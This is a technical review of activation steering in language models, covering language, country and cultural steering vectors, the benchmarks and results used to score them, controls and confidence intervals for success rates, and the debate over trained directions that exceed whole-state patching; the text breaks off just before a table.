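A language vector needs little data. Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, built vectors for 28 languages from FLORES, a public set of parallel sentences, subtracting the average over all the other languages instead of only English. In six models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, vectors built from 100 sentences had a median cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with vectors built from 1,000, a difference in direction of about 8 degrees or less. A few languages needed more sentences, and the lowest similarity was about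 0.86, in Qwen2.5 7B.

### How CLaS-Bench scores a reply

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether a method can make a model reply in a chosen language. It has 70 open-ended questions in each of 32 languages, from Chinese and Spanish to Tibetan and Maltese. One question asks for the basics of quantum computing, and another asks the model to introduce itself as a medieval knight. Native speakers corrected the machine translations. For each target language, the researchers steer the model on all 70 × 32 = 2,240 questions and compute two scores:

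F (language forcing) = share of replies in the target language

R (relevance) = average judge's score / 2

A language-identification program supplies F. For R, Qwen3 8B gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for relevance and coherence, with instructions to ignore which language it is in. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the two:

S = 2FR / (F + R)

If 90% of replies are in the target language but the relevance score is only 0.3, the harmonic mean is S = 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.45, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.6. As in AxBench, the harmonic mean keeps one good score from making up for a bad one.

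S is also low for a method that does nothing. One question in 32 is already in the target language, so F would be about 0.03. Even with a relevance of 0.94, S would be 0.06, far below what RAVEL's ordinary average gives for doing nothing.

However, S combines two averages, and different replies can raise each one. If half the replies are nonsense in the target language and the other half are good answers in the original language, F, R and S are all 0.5, even though no reply is a good answer in the target language. AxBench avoids this by combining its scores for each reply before averaging. Relevance is also scored without checking facts against a reference answer, so a fluent reply with a wrong date could get full marks.

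### Which methods change the language

*CLaS-Bench* compares eight methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and seven on Aya Expanse 8B, a model designed for multilingual use. Two of the methods add an instruction to the question, one in English ("Respond in German") and the other in the target language. The language-neuron method finds individual numbers in the feedforward layers that are active mainly for one language and sets them to their average for the target language.

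The other methods work with directions. The difference-of-means vectors come from ten million tokens of ordinary web text per language, so parallel sentences evidently aren't needed when the sample is large. The classifier method uses the direction that a trained classifier relies on to recognise the target language. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses the direction that best separates one language from the rest, and principal component analysis (PCA) uses the directions in which a language's states vary most. The autoencoder method takes a difference of means over feature activations. All values in the table are percentages.

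| Method | Llama: F | Llama: R | Llama: S | Aya: F | Aya: R | Aya: S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 80.7 | 92.1 | 83.1 |
| Language neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 91.3 | 82.1 | 84.2 |
| Instruction in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 | 94.7 | 87.5 | 90.2 |
| Instruction in target language | 53.5 | 90.4 | 67.3 | 90.6 | 92.4 | 88.9 |
| Classifier direction | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 | 8.6 | 93.8 | 15.0 |
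| Sparse autoencoder | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 | – | – | – |
| LDA | 13.9 | 79.3 | 23.6 | 7.0 | 94.3 | 11.1 |
| PCA | 48.6 | 8.9 | 15.1 | 3.7 | 94.3 | 7.1 |

The PCA result on Llama shows why relevance matters. PCA changed the language almost half the time and would rank fifth of eight by F alone. But its relevance was 8.9%, so most of the replies were useless, and its overall score was the lowest. On Aya, PCA's replies stayed relevant but almost never changed language.

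The overall scores for the two models aren't quite comparable. For Llama, the published S is the harmonic mean of the average F and the average R. For Aya, it is the average of the 32 languages' own scores. On Llama, difference of means would score 81.9 and language neurons 77.9 if S were calculated as it is for Aya, so they would stay in first and second place.

The best-scoring method depends on the model. Difference of means beat both prompts by about 17 points on Llama, but both prompts beat it on Aya. Prompting scored low on Llama partly because the instruction to respond in English almost always failed. Only 3.7% of replies were in English, barely more than the 3.1% of questions that were already in English. Aya followed the same instruction 89.1% of the time. A different prompt might have worked much better on Llama, so these results don't show that steering is generally better than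 prompting.

Even on Llama, the instruction in English scored higher than difference of means for six languages: Tibetan, Georgian, Kazakh, Maltese, Slovak and Swahili. For Georgian, the instruction scored 80.3 and difference of means scored 32.9. So Llama can write relevant Georgian, but the difference-of-means vector usually failed to make it do so.

The sparse autoencoder's score of 42.3 may be too low. Its best result in the discussion of steering strength comes at a strength of 15, but the list of final settings gives 5. The method was also limited to the five layers with public autoencoders.

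The best strength for difference of means depended on the layer. With vectors of length 1, a strength of 1 was enough in Llama's early layers, while the best strength around layer 20 of 32 was 5. High strengths badly damaged the text when applied in early layers, but not in late ones. The study doesn't describe using separate questions to choose these settings, so all the scores may be slightly too high.

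### A target word without a collapse

Schut and colleagues wanted a model to continue an open-ended prompt, such as "They adopted a", with a sentence about a chosen topic in a chosen language. They added one vector for the topic and one for the language. They used a simpler success rule, which required that the sentence contain the target word and that the text not become incoherent or stutter.

The experiment used 72 target words, each with ten prompts in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. The four open models, the smallest with 27 billion parameters, were larger than most in this field. Using 50 prompts for five held-out words, the researchers chose strengths of 5 for the topic vector and 10 for the language vector. They tried every fifth layer for topics and every second layer for languages. On average, 20% to 40% of the layers allowed successful steering. The published success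 rates come from the best layers, which were not chosen on held-out words as the strengths were, so the choice of layer may have inflated the rates.

The rule doesn't separately test the output language. About a fifth of the words look the same in English and French, including "taxi" and "menu", so an English sentence containing one of them could count as a success for French. A language-identification score like F would catch this.

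Topic vectors built from English sentences worked better than those built from sentences in the output language. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that the models choose words such as nouns and verbs in a form close to English, then translate them in later layers. This suggests that someone who wants a French answer about a different topic could build the topic vector from English text and add a separate vector for French.

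### Language features in sparse autoencoders

Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, looked for single features that represent a language. They ran 1,000 parallel sentences in six languages through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature and sentence they took a, the median activation over the sentence's tokens, and computed

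score = average over sentences of [a(target language) − average a(other five languages)]

Suppose one feature activates at 12 on French, 10 on Spanish and 0 on the other languages, while a second activates at 11 on French and 0 on all the other languages. Their scores for French are 12 − 10/5 = 10 and 11 − 0 = 11, so the second ranks higher. Earlier work compared each language only with English, which would favour the first feature even though it responds to Spanish almost as strongly.

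The researchers steered the models by adding the feature's decoder vector to the state, scaled by the score. They first gave the models an English sentence to translate "into a target language" without naming the language, so the language had to come from the steering. For comparison, they named the language in the prompt and tried an earlier method based on language neurons. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which compares the word sequences in an output with those in a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows their published results, averaged over five languages and three models.

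| Method | Replies in the right language | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names the language | 96.7% | 32.1 |
| Autoencoder feature | 92.6% | 11.8 |
| Language neurons | 25.1% | 5.9 |

The feature changes the language almost as well as the prompt does, but its BLEU score is little more than a third as high. Zwirner and colleagues attribute the difference to text that follows the translation. One French output, for example, translates a sentence about cancer detection well and then repeats "2." until it reaches the length limit. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some translations were poor. In a Chinese example about a plane crash, the verb for "crashed" is missing and the part about closing the airport is garbled. Scoring only the text up to the end of the translation would separate the two problems.

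In the second, harder task, Llama read a passage and a question in English and had to answer in German, Spanish or Chinese, with 100 questions for each language. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were correct. The last three columns show the share of all replies that were correct and in the right language.

| Language | Right language: steering | Right language: prompt | Right language: both | Also correct: steering | Also correct: prompt | Also correct: both |
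|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 38% | 36% | 84% | 27% | 27% | 60% |
| Spanish | 80% | 29% | 95% | 44% | 18% | 64% |
| Chinese | 82% | 20% | 96% | 46% | 13% | 55% |

Combining steering with a prompt worked best in all three languages. Among the replies in the right language, accuracy was 4 to 7 percentage points lower with steering alone than with the prompt alone. However, the prompt alone produced only 20 to 36 such replies per language, too few to show that the difference is real. Prompting may have done poorly partly because the model was the base version of Llama, which was not trained to follow instructions.

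Replies continued past the answer in this task too. In *Improving SAE-based Language Steering with Prompting in Large Language Models*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues show a Spanish reply that correctly names biochemists at Rutgers University, then starts a new answer and names them again. A Chinese reply correctly identifies the TRIPS agreement, then adds an invented question. GPT-4 could mark such replies as correct, while BLEU would penalise the extra text.

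*CLaS-Bench* seems to contradict these results, because its language neurons scored far above its sparse autoencoder. The two studies used different methods to find neurons and features, different tasks and different versions of Llama. Zwirner and colleagues also reported only the best of several features for each language, chosen by performance on the task itself. Neither ranking is likely to hold for every implementation.

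### Steering toward Nigeria or Ghana

Country steering changes what a reply is about but not its language. Said and Shock (2026), in *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, tested it in English on Gemma 4 31B. For each of four African countries, they wrote 200 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence about the country's culture and one about a Western equivalent. One pair contrasts the agbada, a robe that Yoruba men wear to parties, with a tuxedo. Said and Shock then took the difference between the two sets' mean activations, rescaled it to length 1, and added it at layer 24 of 60.

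The 40 test prompts name none of the four countries. One is a request for the nickname of "this country's" national football team. Without steering, one output named Australia's Socceroos. At a strength of 50, the vectors for Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa produced the Super Eagles, Black Stars, Harambee Stars and Bafana Bafana, all correct. A random vector of the same length produced England's Three Lions.

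For each vector and strength, the model wrote five replies to each prompt. A reply counted as a hit if either a word list for that prompt or Gemini 3 Pro linked it to the target country. The last column shows results under a stricter rule that required both to link it to the target country, with the best strength chosen again for that rule.

| Target | Best strength | Hit rate | Random vectors | Both scorers agree |
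|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 40 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| South Africa | 40 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Ghana | 50 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Kenya | 50 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.54 |

The gap between the country vectors and the random ones is much too large to be due to chance, even though Said and Shock chose the strengths using the same prompts they scored. The exact rates are less certain. The rate for Nigeria falls from 0.89 to 0.62 under the stricter rule, and even that may be too high, because Gemini received the word list's result before producing its own. The study also doesn't compare steering with a prompt that simply names the country.

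At lower strengths, the vectors for neighbouring cultures were hard to tell apart. With the Ghana vector at a strength of 30, 39.1% of replies pointed to Nigeria and 38.6% to Ghana. At 50, Ghana was clearly ahead, but 15.0% still pointed to Nigeria. The way the vectors were built may contribute to this. If the Western averages are similar for all four countries, the Ghana vector before rescaling is approximately

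(Ghana − average of the four countries) + (average of the four countries − West)

The second part is common to all four vectors and isn't specific to Ghana. Subtracting sentences about other African countries would remove much of it. Said and Shock didn't test this, and they mention shared culture as another possible cause. Some of the overlap appears in their word lists, where suya, a spiced meat skewer, is a strong sign of Nigeria and a weaker sign of Ghana.

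At the highest strengths, references to the target country became less common, and so did references to the other three. Yet about 97% of the country-steered replies at a strength of 60 still passed an automatic check for coherence. To pass, a reply needed at least five words and a repetition score below 0.6:

repetition = 1 − (number of different words / total number of words)

This check can detect a reply that repeats "Lagos" twenty times, but not one that drifts to an unrelated subject. A researcher who raised the strength until the text broke down would therefore exceed the strength at which the vector worked best. Random vectors damaged the text more, and about 85% of replies passed the check at a strength of 50.

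The hit rate also depended on the text that supplied the activations. When Said and Shock averaged the activations over the plain sentences, the best hit rate was 49% for Nigeria and 16% for Ghana. When they put the same sentences in a chat prompt that asked the model to complete them, the rates rose to 89% and 71%. Using only the last token of that prompt gave similar rates, 86% and 70%. Ye and colleagues, however, found that the last token worked clearly better.

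### Giving local answers without naming the country

Veselovsky and colleagues wanted a model to give answers that suit the user's country without being told where the user lives. They wrote questions with one American answer and one local answer, such as two cities or two first names, for users in Turkey, Russia, France and Bangladesh, and also included an American version. To build the vector for Turkey, they took prompts with and without the sentence "I live in Turkey" and computed the difference between the two sets' average states at the last token.

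The table gives the share of local answers from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. CulturalBench is an existing set of questions about everyday culture, and another language model generated the questions in the last row.

| Questions | No steering | Steering | Prompt names the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.43 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| First names | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| CulturalBench | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
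| Model-written questions | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

For cities, steering closed about 65% of the gap between no steering and the explicit prompt, but for CulturalBench it closed only 16%. Random guessing between two options would score 0.5, so the gains in the last two rows are small in practice.

A vector could also do well on these questions by steering away from America instead of toward Turkey. Veselovsky and colleagues found some evidence for such a general direction. When they averaged the vectors for all the other countries and applied the average to Russia, the share of local answers rose from 0.55 to 0.69, compared with 0.74 for the vector built for Russia. The improvement was similar when they offered answers from several cultures, so avoiding the American option can't explain the whole effect.

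Steering had a clearer advantage in longer texts. The researchers generated 30 versions of each of 24 short stories and measured how similar the versions were. Averaged over five languages, the similarity was 0.33 without steering, 0.34 with steering and 0.37 when the prompt named the country. A language model also judged the steered stories to be less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture than the prompted ones, but no readers from those cultures checked its judgments.

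### Language vectors and local knowledge

Veselovsky and colleagues tested whether a language vector also brings out local facts. They built language vectors by subtracting the states for English questions from those for translated questions. On the same task, these vectors worked less well than those built from "I live in Turkey", which suggests that language and local knowledge are at least partly separate inside a model.

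Al Ghussin and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale at SemEval-2026, a competition for language-processing systems. The questions concern everyday culture, such as which sport men in Ireland like to watch most. In the multiple-choice version, the system only has to pick a letter, so changing the language of the reply can't raise the score. Their entry added language vectors to Qwen2.5 72B and scored 86.96%, seventh of 17 teams. The score is weak evidence about steering, because most of it could come from the model and a prompt that named the region.

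The later comparison with the same models unsteered is more informative. Steering improved accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points for any one region and language, and it lowered accuracy for others. The average gain for a given configuration was less than half a point. The best layer differed between prompts and between multiple-choice and short-answer questions, so no single setting suited them all. Random vectors barely changed accuracy. The language vectors changed it somewhat more, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it.

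Part of the problem is that many countries can share a language. The researchers used the same Spanish vector for questions about Spain, Mexico and Ecuador, so it couldn't favour Mexican facts over Spanish ones. They used a Malay vector for the Chinese-language questions about Singapore. The strength may also have been too low. They added vectors of length 1 at a strength of 1, while the states in one Qwen model described earlier were about 1,577 long. Raising the strength to 3 or 5 didn't solve the problem, because it often reduced accuracy when applied in the early layers.

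Language vectors can still improve accuracy when the language itself makes a question hard. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct six worked maths problems in English, followed by a problem in one of 12 other languages. They built each vector from parallel English and target-language examples, and used separate validation questions to choose the layer, the strength and the tokens to steer. Average accuracy rose from 61.0% to 65.9%. It reached only 62.4% with random vectors of the same length and 62.1% with vectors for the most distant language, so most of the gain depended on using the right language. The maths problems contain all the information needed to solve them, whereas a question about Irish sport requires a fact, and there is no particular reason to expect a vector made from translated sentences to carry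 it.

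## Checks that a high success rate needs

Kirtane and Huang could attribute most of their gain to the target language because they had also tested random vectors and vectors for a distant language. Any success rate needs comparisons like these. It makes sense to run the easiest comparisons first, since a vector that fails them isn't worth testing further.

### The unsteered score and control vectors

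The first check is to run the model without steering and score its answers against the target, which shows how many successes would have happened anyway. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), models with no steering and no instruction in the prompt still met about 7% to 12% of the formatting requirements in one test. The same problem arises with facts when the unsteered answer already matches the target, as can happen with shared answers such as "English" or the euro. Experimenters can subtract the unsteered rate, but it is cleaner to drop the prompts that already produce the target answer, because every remaining success is then a changed answer.

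Steering with a sparse autoencoder needs two more baselines. The first passes the autoencoder's reconstruction to the rest of the model without changing any features, to measure how much the reconstruction alone changes the answer. The second, which Deng and colleagues did not run in their country experiments, ablates the original country's features without amplifying any others.

The next check is to add a random vector of the same length at the same layer and positions. This shows whether any disturbance of that size would have a similar effect. A single random vector isn't enough, because some have much larger effects than others. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 20 of them on models that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. In one model, CheXOne, all three selected steering vectors scored within or near the range of the random ones, so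 their effect on the score wasn't evidence that they carried information about pneumonia.

Random vectors are easy to beat when the target is a specific word, because a random push hardly ever produces "Abuja". A Nigeria vector could pass this test even if it only pushed the model toward African capitals in general. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) proposes a stricter control, a vector built the same way for a competing target. For Nigeria, the experimenter could build a Ghana vector from matching prompts and compare how much each vector raises the probability of "Abuja", which cancels out any effect the two share.

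This comparison has little power if the two vectors are nearly parallel. For vectors of equal length with cosine similarity c, the average advantage of each vector on its own target is, to first order, a fraction

√((1 − c)/2)

of what an edit of the same size could achieve along the direction that separates them. At a similarity of 0.98, the fraction is only 10%.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, use another control in SteerScope, their benchmark of 23 methods. They shuffle the positive and negative examples before taking the difference of means. The resulting vector comes from the same text as the real one but has no consistent connection to the target.

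### Separate prompts and new wordings

Trying many settings raises the best score even if all of them are equally good. Suppose 20 combinations of layer and strength each have a true success rate of 50%, and an experimenter tests each on 27 prompts. If the results were independent, the best combination would score about 68% on average. Neighbouring strengths tend to succeed on the same prompts, so the real inflation is usually smaller. Choosing the settings on one set of prompts and scoring them on another removes this inflation. Ye and colleagues repeated this procedure over five random splits, so their result doesn't depend on one lucky split. In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method on the same prompts they used for scoring, and they acknowledge that this may make some results optimistic.

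Related prompts should stay on the same side of the split. If Nigeria is a target in both sets, success on the second set can't show whether the settings work for a new country. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) assign each group of related items to a single set in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*

Their main experiment shows why steering vectors need testing on new wordings. They built difference-of-means vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation, with A always meaning taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters, keeping the vector, layer and strength fixed. A vector for "expected" should now favour whichever letter stands for "expected". If it still favours C, it encodes the letter rather than the meaning.

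The table shows how far the vectors moved the log odds toward each, averaged over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and corrected for the effect of random vectors.

| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Shift toward the old letter | Shift toward the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as in construction) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
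| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

With the original letters, the vectors seemed to work very well. After every reassignment, they steered the models more towards the old letter than towards the intended meaning, and in two cases they moved the models away from the intended answer. On questions about whether an action is bad, acceptable or good, however, they mostly steered towards the meaning. A "Paris" vector built from quiz questions with Paris as option B could have the same fault, and relabelling or removing the options would reveal it.

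A vector can also keep its effect when the prompt is worded differently, while the rest of the reply gets worse. In SteerScope, steering tuned on English instructions often still produced the target concept when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, but the replies lost more relevance and fluency than they did in English.

### A plain instruction and unrelated questions

If the aim is only to get a certain answer, steering should be compared with adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "Answer as if the question were about Nigeria", because a method can work and still be no better than prompting. Prompting beat steering on average in AxBench, and SteerScope supports that result with more methods and more kinds of side effect. On Gemma 2 2B and 9B, any activation steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage elsewhere.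 On the 9B model, for example, one trained method raised the concept score by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but worsened the other measures by an average of 0.12 after normalisation.

If a researcher only wants to know how a model represents countries, steering doesn't have to work better than a prompt. The prompt is still worth running to check that the model can produce the target fact.

The last check is to ask unrelated questions, which can reveal damage outside the steered prompts. Yang and colleagues test general knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and responses to harmful requests, and compare each score with the unsteered model's on the same prompts. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) points out that researchers usually check only a few measures they chose themselves, and tests the effects of steering across 67 behaviours in three models.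 For a vector that steers from China to Nigeria, the most informative questions are probably those closest to the steered prompts, because a model could solve mathematics problems normally and still give Abuja as the capital of Ghana.

When Yang and colleagues increased the steering strength, side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. A fair comparison of two methods therefore needs similar success rates.

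### What small samples can show

A success rate from a few dozen prompts is only a rough estimate of the rate on all similar prompts. The usual 95% interval for a rate p from n trials is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

If all 27 of 27 trials succeed, p is 1 and the interval has no width, as if the true rate were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this method for small evaluations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several alternatives on simulated and real data and recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no scores. It contains every true rate π that satisfies

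|p − π| ≤ 1.96 √(π(1 − π)/n)

The standard error now depends on the true rate instead of the observed one, so it isn't zero when every trial succeeds. With n successes in n trials, the lower limit is n/(n + 3.84), or about 0.88 for 27 trials.

The next table applies the formula to results from Deng and colleagues' country experiments. The last row is a hypothetical check for collateral change.

| Result | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
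|---|---|---|
| Country changed to Japan, 2B model: 27 of 27 | 1.00 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Changed to Japan's currency, 2B model: 4 of 18 | 0.22 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Changed to Japan's currency, 9B model: 13 of 18 | 0.72 | 0.49 to 0.88 |
| Country changed, all targets, 2B model: 258 of 270 | 0.96 | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| Unrelated answers that changed: 0 of 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.07 |

A perfect score on 27 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of one in eight. The low rate for Japan's currency in the smaller model is very imprecise, but chance alone probably doesn't explain why it differs from the larger model's rate. Even if none of 50 unrelated answers change, the true rate of collateral changes could still be 7%.

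These intervals treat the trials as independent, but they aren't. All 27 trials toward Japan use the same group of Japan features, so a flaw in that group would affect all of them. The trials also cover only three relations, with nine questions for each that differ only in the original country. If the nine always succeeded or failed together, 27 successes would count as only three independent ones, and the interval would start at 0.44.

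*GYROval* (2026) gives a formula from survey statistics for this loss of information, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. In the 270 trials that changed only the country, all 12 failures were for Poland and Spain, six each. This gives a correlation of about 0.17 between trials with the same target, and a design effect of about 5.5. The 270 trials are therefore about as informative as 50 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 0.86 and 0.99.

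Even this is a rough estimate, because the experiment had ten countries and *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for standard corrections of this kind. Adding countries would help much more than adding wordings for the same ten. Generating several replies to each question doesn't solve the problem, because treating repeated samples as independent makes the standard error too small, as *evalci* (2026) notes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging the replies to each question, then computing the standard error across questions.

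### Replacing the whole state

A vector can pass every check so far without being what the model itself uses for the fact. Tanyel and Ayvaz showed that a larger effect is not better evidence that the model uses the vector. They compared trained directions with whole-state patching, which runs a model on two prompts and replaces the entire state at a chosen place in the first run with the state from the second. If the prompts ask about the languages of two cities, the effect is the change in the log odds of the second city's language over the first city's.

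Whole-state patching involves no training, so it can transfer only what the model computed from the second prompt. The output depends only on the state at the last layer and last token, so replacing that state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz call this the total effect, T.

A trained direction transfers much less. If Δ is the difference between the two states and d is a direction of length 1, copying along d adds only (d · Δ)d to the first state. This can still change the answer by more than T, although one might expect T to be the maximum. Tanyel and Ayvaz used distributed alignment search to train one direction for all the city-to-language questions in Llama 3.2 3B. Copying along it changed the log odds by about 2.7 times T, and the effect was above T on all 100 test pairs. They chose this example because it was typical of the tasks with two possible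 answers, across which the median effect was 2.68 times T.

To see how a part can do more than the whole, let w be the gradient of the log odds, which gives their response to a small change in each number of the state. To first order, meaning that curvature is ignored, adding v to the state changes the log odds by w · v. If d(1), d(2) and so on are perpendicular directions that together span the state, then

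Σ (d(k) · Δ)(w · d(k)) = w · Δ

The left side is the sum of the effects of copying each direction separately, and the right side is the effect of copying the whole state. Copying one direction can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole state only if the effects of the other directions add up to a negative number.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two numbers, in which Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1):

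| What the patch copies | Change to the state | Effect on the log odds |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The perpendicular direction (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The two prompts have the same second number, but copying along the slanted direction changes it by 0.354, which changes the log odds. Copying along the perpendicular direction as well would undo this change, but the patch leaves that direction out. The extra effect therefore comes from a change to the state that replacing the prompt would never make.

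The possible excess depends on the angle θ between the average change of state and the direction to which the log odds respond. When all pairs share the same two answers, the largest effect that one direction can have is approximately

(T/2)(1 + 1/cos θ)

At 45 degrees this is 1.21 times T, as in the example. The median angle in such tasks was 79.7 degrees, which gives about 3.3 times T.

### Changing the training objective

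The usual training objective for these directions is cross-entropy, which keeps improving as the second answer becomes more probable, so it doesn't stop the effect from growing past T. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced it with the squared difference between the direction's effect and T for each pair. They tested both objectives on 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, starting from the same random directions. With cross-entropy, the median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. With the new objective, the effect was typically within 3% of T. Both objectives used the same model and data, so most of the excess must come from the objective.

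The excess was about as large when only the subject's number changed as when the noun changed too, as it did in some grammar tasks (from "senators" to "minister", for example). This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the prompts differ in a second way, which pushes the answer back when the whole state changes.

Testing on new prompts doesn't reveal the problem either. On RAVEL prompts kept out of training, the trained direction clearly exceeded T in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could. New prompts expose effects specific to the training examples, but this push is common to all prompts. It also persisted in larger models, and its effect relative to T rose by about 9% per task from Qwen2.5 7B to 32B.

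Inside the network, the state at one token carries only part of the information, so the trained direction has to be compared with patching the whole state at the same place, rather than with the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz made this comparison at 18,221 places in six small models, and the direction trained with cross-entropy had the larger effect at 16,489 of them. In one task, a film review changed from positive to negative. At the verb, in layer 10 of Qwen2.5 0.5B, replacing the whole state had an effect of 0.09 T, while copying along the trained direction had an effect of 0.86 T. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze the attention weights in the later layers, nearly all of the difference disappeared, so the direction worked mainly by making the model attend more to the verb.

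They propose three steps for reporting the effect of a trained direction:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, with a confidence interval. Since a state may matter only in combination with another, also replace it together with one other part of the sentence and take the larger contribution.
2. Report the trained direction's effect divided by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
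3. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect, don't take the trained direction's effect as evidence that the model uses that place.

The measurement is also repeated at every step with attention frozen. A ratio below 1 isn't evidence against a direction, because the reference can include a contribution from a second part of the sentence.

Tanyel and Ayvaz caution that their numbers apply to copying between runs, not to adding a steering vector. Under their first-order theory, copying along a difference of means can match the effect of copying the whole state but can't exceed it, so a direction found by averaging is safer in this respect than a trained one. Steering loses some of that protection because the experimenter can multiply the vector by any strength. For a China-to-Nigeria vector, a natural reference would be the effect of replacing the state in the China prompt with the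 state from the same question about Nigeria, at the same layer and token. If steering moves the log odds several times as far, the extra movement isn't evidence about how the model stores capitals.

### The dispute over idle pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a trained direction can work through a pathway that is normally inactive. Such a direction combines a part that differs between the prompts but has no influence on the output with a part that could influence the output but doesn't differ between the prompts. Copying the activation along this direction from one prompt to another uses the difference in the first part to activate the second.

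Replacing the activation along a trained direction in a GPT-2-XL feedforward layer with its value from a prompt about the Colosseum made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Removing the part of the direction that didn't influence the output eliminated the effect, and replacing the layer's entire activation had almost no effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They showed that the proposed test can also label a direction illusory when everyone agrees it is genuine, and they think such effects reflect how networks spread information across many numbers. They also objected that the Eiffel Tower direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it may only make the model return "Rome". This objection is strong against the factual example but weaker against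 Makelov and colleagues' other main experiment, which tested a direction on new names and sentences.

Whole-state patching measures how much of each effect the model produces by itself, but it doesn't determine what to call these effects. A larger effect from patching a direction than from patching the whole state doesn't prove that the direction is the wrong one. In the experiment with names, Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that they considered faithful to the model's computation, and it too had a larger effect than the whole state.

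### Two claims and what to report

"The model now answers Abuja" and "this vector is how the model represents Nigeria" are separate claims. The unsteered score, control vectors, separate prompts and new wordings test the first. If the vector succeeds more often than whole-state patching, that weakens the second claim, because part of the effect comes from a change the model doesn't make when the question is about Nigeria. It doesn't weaken the first, because the answer did change. Researchers therefore need the comparison with whole-state patching if they are studying how the model stores facts, but not if they only want to change the answer.

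A report of steering success should state:

- the model, the matching rule, and the number of prompts, wordings and targets
- the success rate for each target, with an interval that allows for related prompts
- the unsteered rate under the same rule
- the rates for random vectors and for a vector toward a competing target
- how many layers and strengths the researchers tried, and on which prompts they chose them
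- the rate on new wordings, and the rate for a plain instruction in the prompt
- how answers to unrelated questions changed from the unsteered run
- for any claim about how the model works, the effect of whole-state patching at the same place

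## Why some targets, examples and models resist

Suppose the prompt is about China's currency and the target answer is Nigeria's capital. "Yuan", "Accra", "naira", "Lagos" and a string of repeated tokens are all failures, but they probably have different causes. The wrong answer therefore helps narrow down what went wrong, though most wrong answers have more than one possible cause and need a further test.

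### No change at all

If the model still answers "yuan", the experimenter should first ask it directly for Nigeria's capital. If it answers "Abuja", it has the fact, and the experimenter should next replace the whole state at the chosen layer and token with the state from that direct question. If the answer still doesn't change, the layer or token is wrong. If it does change, the location is suitable, but the vector is too weak or lacks something the whole state contains.

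Some models respond poorly even after a long search for good settings. Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models. Their 11 tasks were naming capitals, giving antonyms, forming the past tense, and translating between English and four other languages in both directions. An answer was correct only if its token was the model's most likely next token. They compared each vector with worked examples in the prompt:

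peak recovery = highest accuracy with the vector and no examples / accuracy with five examples and no vector

If a model names 80% of capitals correctly after five examples and 60% with the best vector, its peak recovery is 0.75. The formula in the paper's appendix divides the results for each prompt, which would mean dividing by zero whenever the model was wrong with five examples. The researchers presumably divided the averages instead.

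The search for task vectors covered only layers. For function vectors, it also covered eight strengths from 0.5 to 64 and eight attention-head counts from 2 to 1,024. That makes 2,048 combinations in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. The table shows how many model-task pairs exceeded each level of recovery.

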